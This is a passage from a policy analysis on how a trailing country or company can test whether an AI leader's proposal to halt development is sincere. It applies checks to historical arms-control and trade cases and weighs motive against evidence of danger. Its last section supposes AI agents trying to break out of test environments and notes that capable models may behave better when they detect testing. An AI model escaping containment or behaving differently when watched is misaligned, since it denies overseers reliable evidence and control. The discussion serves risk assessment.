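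Patell and Guest doubt that sunk or installment costs can reassure a rival who fears domination, because an aggressive country could accept them, wait until it is strong enough, and then do as it likes. Tied hands are better in principle, but American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if the country gains, and other countries can't easily punish a dominant power. Patell and Guest think reducible costs are among the more promising options, though governments have little experience with them and the deposit would have to be very large.

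The argument concerns a country that keeps developing AI until it might dominate the others. A halt that holds prevents this, so the leader has less to gain by waiting, and ordinary concessions should be worth more. But a follower that expects the halt to fail has good reason to doubt those concessions.

### What a follower can check

A follower could first check which developer the rule would stop first. If each developer must halt on reaching the leader's present level, the leader stops immediately while the follower can continue, so a leader trying to protect its advantage would avoid such a rule. It also matters how much earlier the leader stops, since it loses almost nothing by stopping a week early.

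Another test is whether the leader will accept inspection by people the follower trusts. Inspectors have to establish that the systems they know about obey the rule and that there are no others. Patell and Guest think that ruling out other systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. Such tracking would be a much bigger problem for a leader planning a secret programme than for one that meant to comply.

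The leader's record from when it was behind is useful because nobody can change it now. Spence calls such a fixed attribute an "index", as opposed to a signal. But the follower must check whom the earlier proposal would have helped. Elon Musk supported a pause in 2023, and he endorsed Amodei's essay in 2026, according to The Straits Times. His positions were consistent, but his AI business trailed the leaders both times. Someone who had supported a universal halt when it would have kept them behind would have the strongest record.

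The follower should then check whether the leader is also dropping measures outside the agreement that are meant to widen its lead. A leader that wants a halt for safety can usually accept relaxing those measures while the halt lasts, whereas an opportunist would want to keep both the measures and the halt. Some restrictions have another purpose, such as keeping chips out of weapons programmes, so the fairest test is whether the leader relaxes the ones that officials have defended as ways to stay ahead.

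Someone who fears a particular danger can normally say what would reassure them, so a follower can ask the leader what evidence would persuade it to raise the threshold. A leader that only wants to keep its advantage can easily name such evidence, but it then risks the evidence turning up, provided that someone other than the leader judges it.

A date or condition for ending the halt also helps distinguish caution from opportunism. A sincere leader loses little by accepting one, while an opportunist loses much of what it wanted, unless the leader also decides whether the parties have met the condition.

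### The seven cases

The table applies these checks to what the leading side proposed in each case. The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty belong to one case but have separate rows because their terms were very different. "Never behind" means the proposer had no record from a time when it was behind.

| Proposal | Binds proposer first | Accepts inspection | Same view when behind | Drops other measures to widen lead | Names evidence for a higher threshold | Date or condition for release |
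|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade and patent rules | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Baruch Plan | No | Partly | Never behind | No | No | Partly |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| 1996 test ban | Partly | Partly | Never behind | No | No | No |
| US chip controls | No | No | Never behind | No | No | No |
| Amodei's September essay, towards China | Partly | Partly | Unclear | No | Partly | Partly |
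| Amodei's November plan, towards rival companies | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Partly |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Yes |

On trade, Britain abolished its tariffs before most of its rivals, but only once its manufacturers had little to fear from imports. The WTO reviews the policies of the largest traders most often, but the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body since 2017. Britain lifted its ban on exporting machinery in 1843, though rich countries later combined freer trade with stricter patents.

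The Baruch Plan would have put American nuclear plants under international control, but only at a late stage. Its final stage would have ended the American monopoly, but no date was attached to it. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promises negotiations on disarmament without saying when they must succeed. (The "No" for its sponsors' record refers to the Soviet Union, which had resisted international control in 1946.)

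The United States stopped nuclear testing almost four years before China did, but it had conducted more than 20 times as many tests as China. It hosts monitoring stations for the 1996 test-ban treaty, but it has not ratified the treaty, which helps keep on-site inspections from starting.

Amodei's September essay proposes that American companies accept evaluators and limits without waiting for China, but that China face tighter restrictions from the beginning. He reports that the evaluators have started work at Anthropic, but has not offered to admit any chosen by Beijing. The pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 would have helped Anthropic, which was then behind OpenAI, yet Amodei now says it "made little sense". He has therefore changed his position, but not in the way self-interest alone would predict. American companies could continue development if outside evaluators confirmed that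 a model's safeguards were good enough, but no finding about safety would lift the restrictions on China. In November Amodei still wanted the United States to be "holding the line on export controls".

On the November plan, Anthropic began a 14-day wait before any law required one, but that is much shorter than the wait it wants for everyone. Its record from 2023 is as ambiguous here as in its dealings with China. Although it has supported exemptions for small companies, Amodei's preferred capability trigger favours companies with large safety teams. An agency could extend the waiting period beyond its fixed length.

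Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production, and no inspectors check it, although air monitoring can catch large violations. The United States restricted CFC sprays long before DuPont had substitutes to sell, but DuPont itself opposed regulation until 1986. Rich countries paid to convert factories, but their companies kept control of the patents.

American officials said openly that the chip controls were meant to keep the US ahead, and the controls fail every check that applies to them, which is reassuring about the method. The Montreal Protocol does best, even though DuPont expected to make money from it, so the checks are a better guide to a policy's terms than to its supporters' motives. The results also shouldn't be added up into a score, because naming evidence that would justify a higher threshold is much easier than giving up export controls, and an opportunist would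 begin with the easy steps. A Chinese official who was 30% confident in American sincerity before September would have had little reason to become much more or less confident.

### Why honest people can fail and dishonest ones can pass

The two types of leader in the example are caricatures. Some people in a government fear AI, some fear China, and others worry about the next election, and a proposal needs support from several of these groups. The question of whether the United States is sincere may therefore have no answer. It is more useful to ask what its government would do if safety and the lead came into conflict, for instance if evidence appeared that the trigger was too low.

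A leader's motives can also change, because the people in charge may be replaced or may develop new ambitions as their power grows. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift problem." A concession by one president is weak evidence about the next. Concessions that the leader has to keep making help a little, because the follower will notice when they stop.

People's interests can also shape their beliefs without anyone lying. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave people the same documents from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and asked them to predict the judge's award. Those assigned to argue for the injured motorcyclist predicted a much larger award than those assigned to the defence, even though accurate predictions earned a bonus. When people learned which side they were on only after reading the documents, far fewer negotiations broke down. A leader may likewise come to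 believe sincerely that the danger begins just above its own best system. Such a leader would send every costly signal, because it really values the halt at 10. One remedy is to agree on what counts as dangerous before anyone knows whom the definition will bind, though in AI the leader usually already has a good idea of whom that will be.

Sincere leaders may have good reasons to refuse a concession. Gan cites research by Coe and Vaynman arguing that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country to attack. An inspector who can confirm what a model does may also learn how to build it. A concession can also make the world less safe. In Gan's simulations, some rules that slow only the leader make it less likely to cause a catastrophe but raise the total risk, because a follower that is still racing catches up just when the systems are most dangerous.

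This affects how a follower should read a refusal. If security worries reduced the share of sincere leaders who would make the concession in the earlier example from 90% to 50%, a refusal would lower the follower's confidence that the leader is sincere from 30% to 21%, rather than to 5%. A concession would also be less convincing, raising that confidence only to 52%.

Followers can be insincere too. A follower that just wants to keep going can call every offer a trick, or demand a concession so large that no honest leader would make it. In the example, any demand above 10 amounts to a refusal. The leader can respond by asking the follower to state publicly, in advance, which concession would be enough. If the leader then makes that concession and the follower demands more, other countries will know whom to blame. If the follower never says what would be enough, that is also some evidence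 that it is insincere.

### When a self-interested proposal is right

A proposer's motive does not determine whether the proposal is sound. DuPont expected to profit from a ban on CFCs, but CFCs were still destroying the ozone layer. If a leader trying to protect its advantage proposed a halt just below a real danger, a follower that refused because of the motive would still run into that danger. A sincere leader may also be wrong about where the danger lies.

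The leader's motive still matters because it affects whether the leader will keep its promises. It also affects how far to trust evidence that only the leader has seen, but not evidence that the follower can check for itself.

That evidence can change what the follower should do. Roussel and colleagues' formula for when a follower should join a mutual pause includes the chance that a country that wins by racing will lose control, but not the leader's motive. If that chance is 15%, a follower with a 12% chance of winning should join when the harm from a catastrophe is at least 3.6 times the value of a safe victory. The threshold falls to 1.8 times if the chance of losing control is 30%, and rises to 5.9 times if it is 5%.

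Some evidence about the danger comes from people with no lead to protect. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. A company's admissions about its own failures are also useful, because it has little to gain from exaggerating them unless it expects to profit from the rules that follow. Amodei's case for slowing down relies heavily on the incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, but he adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

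Neither surveys nor incidents show where a trigger should be. To find out, researchers would have to test increasingly capable models and record how often their safeguards fail. Suppose AI agents never try to break out of a test environment at the follower's level, do so once in 1,000 runs at a slightly higher level, and once in 20 at the leader's. That would justify an early trigger, whoever had proposed it. If the failure rate stayed low and flat up to the leader's level, the follower would have a good case for a higher trigger.

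Such tests need many runs. After 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. Capable models may also behave better when they detect that they are being tested, so a failure is stronger evidence of danger than a clean record is of safety.

The follower can't run the most important tests on its own because it doesn't have a model as good as the leader's. The leader could let the follower's scientists choose the tests and run them on the leader's best system, at the leader's site and without access to the weights. This would reveal some information about what the system can do, but it could also expose any exaggeration of the danger. If the leader was right, the results would give the follower a reason to stop that didn't depend on trust.
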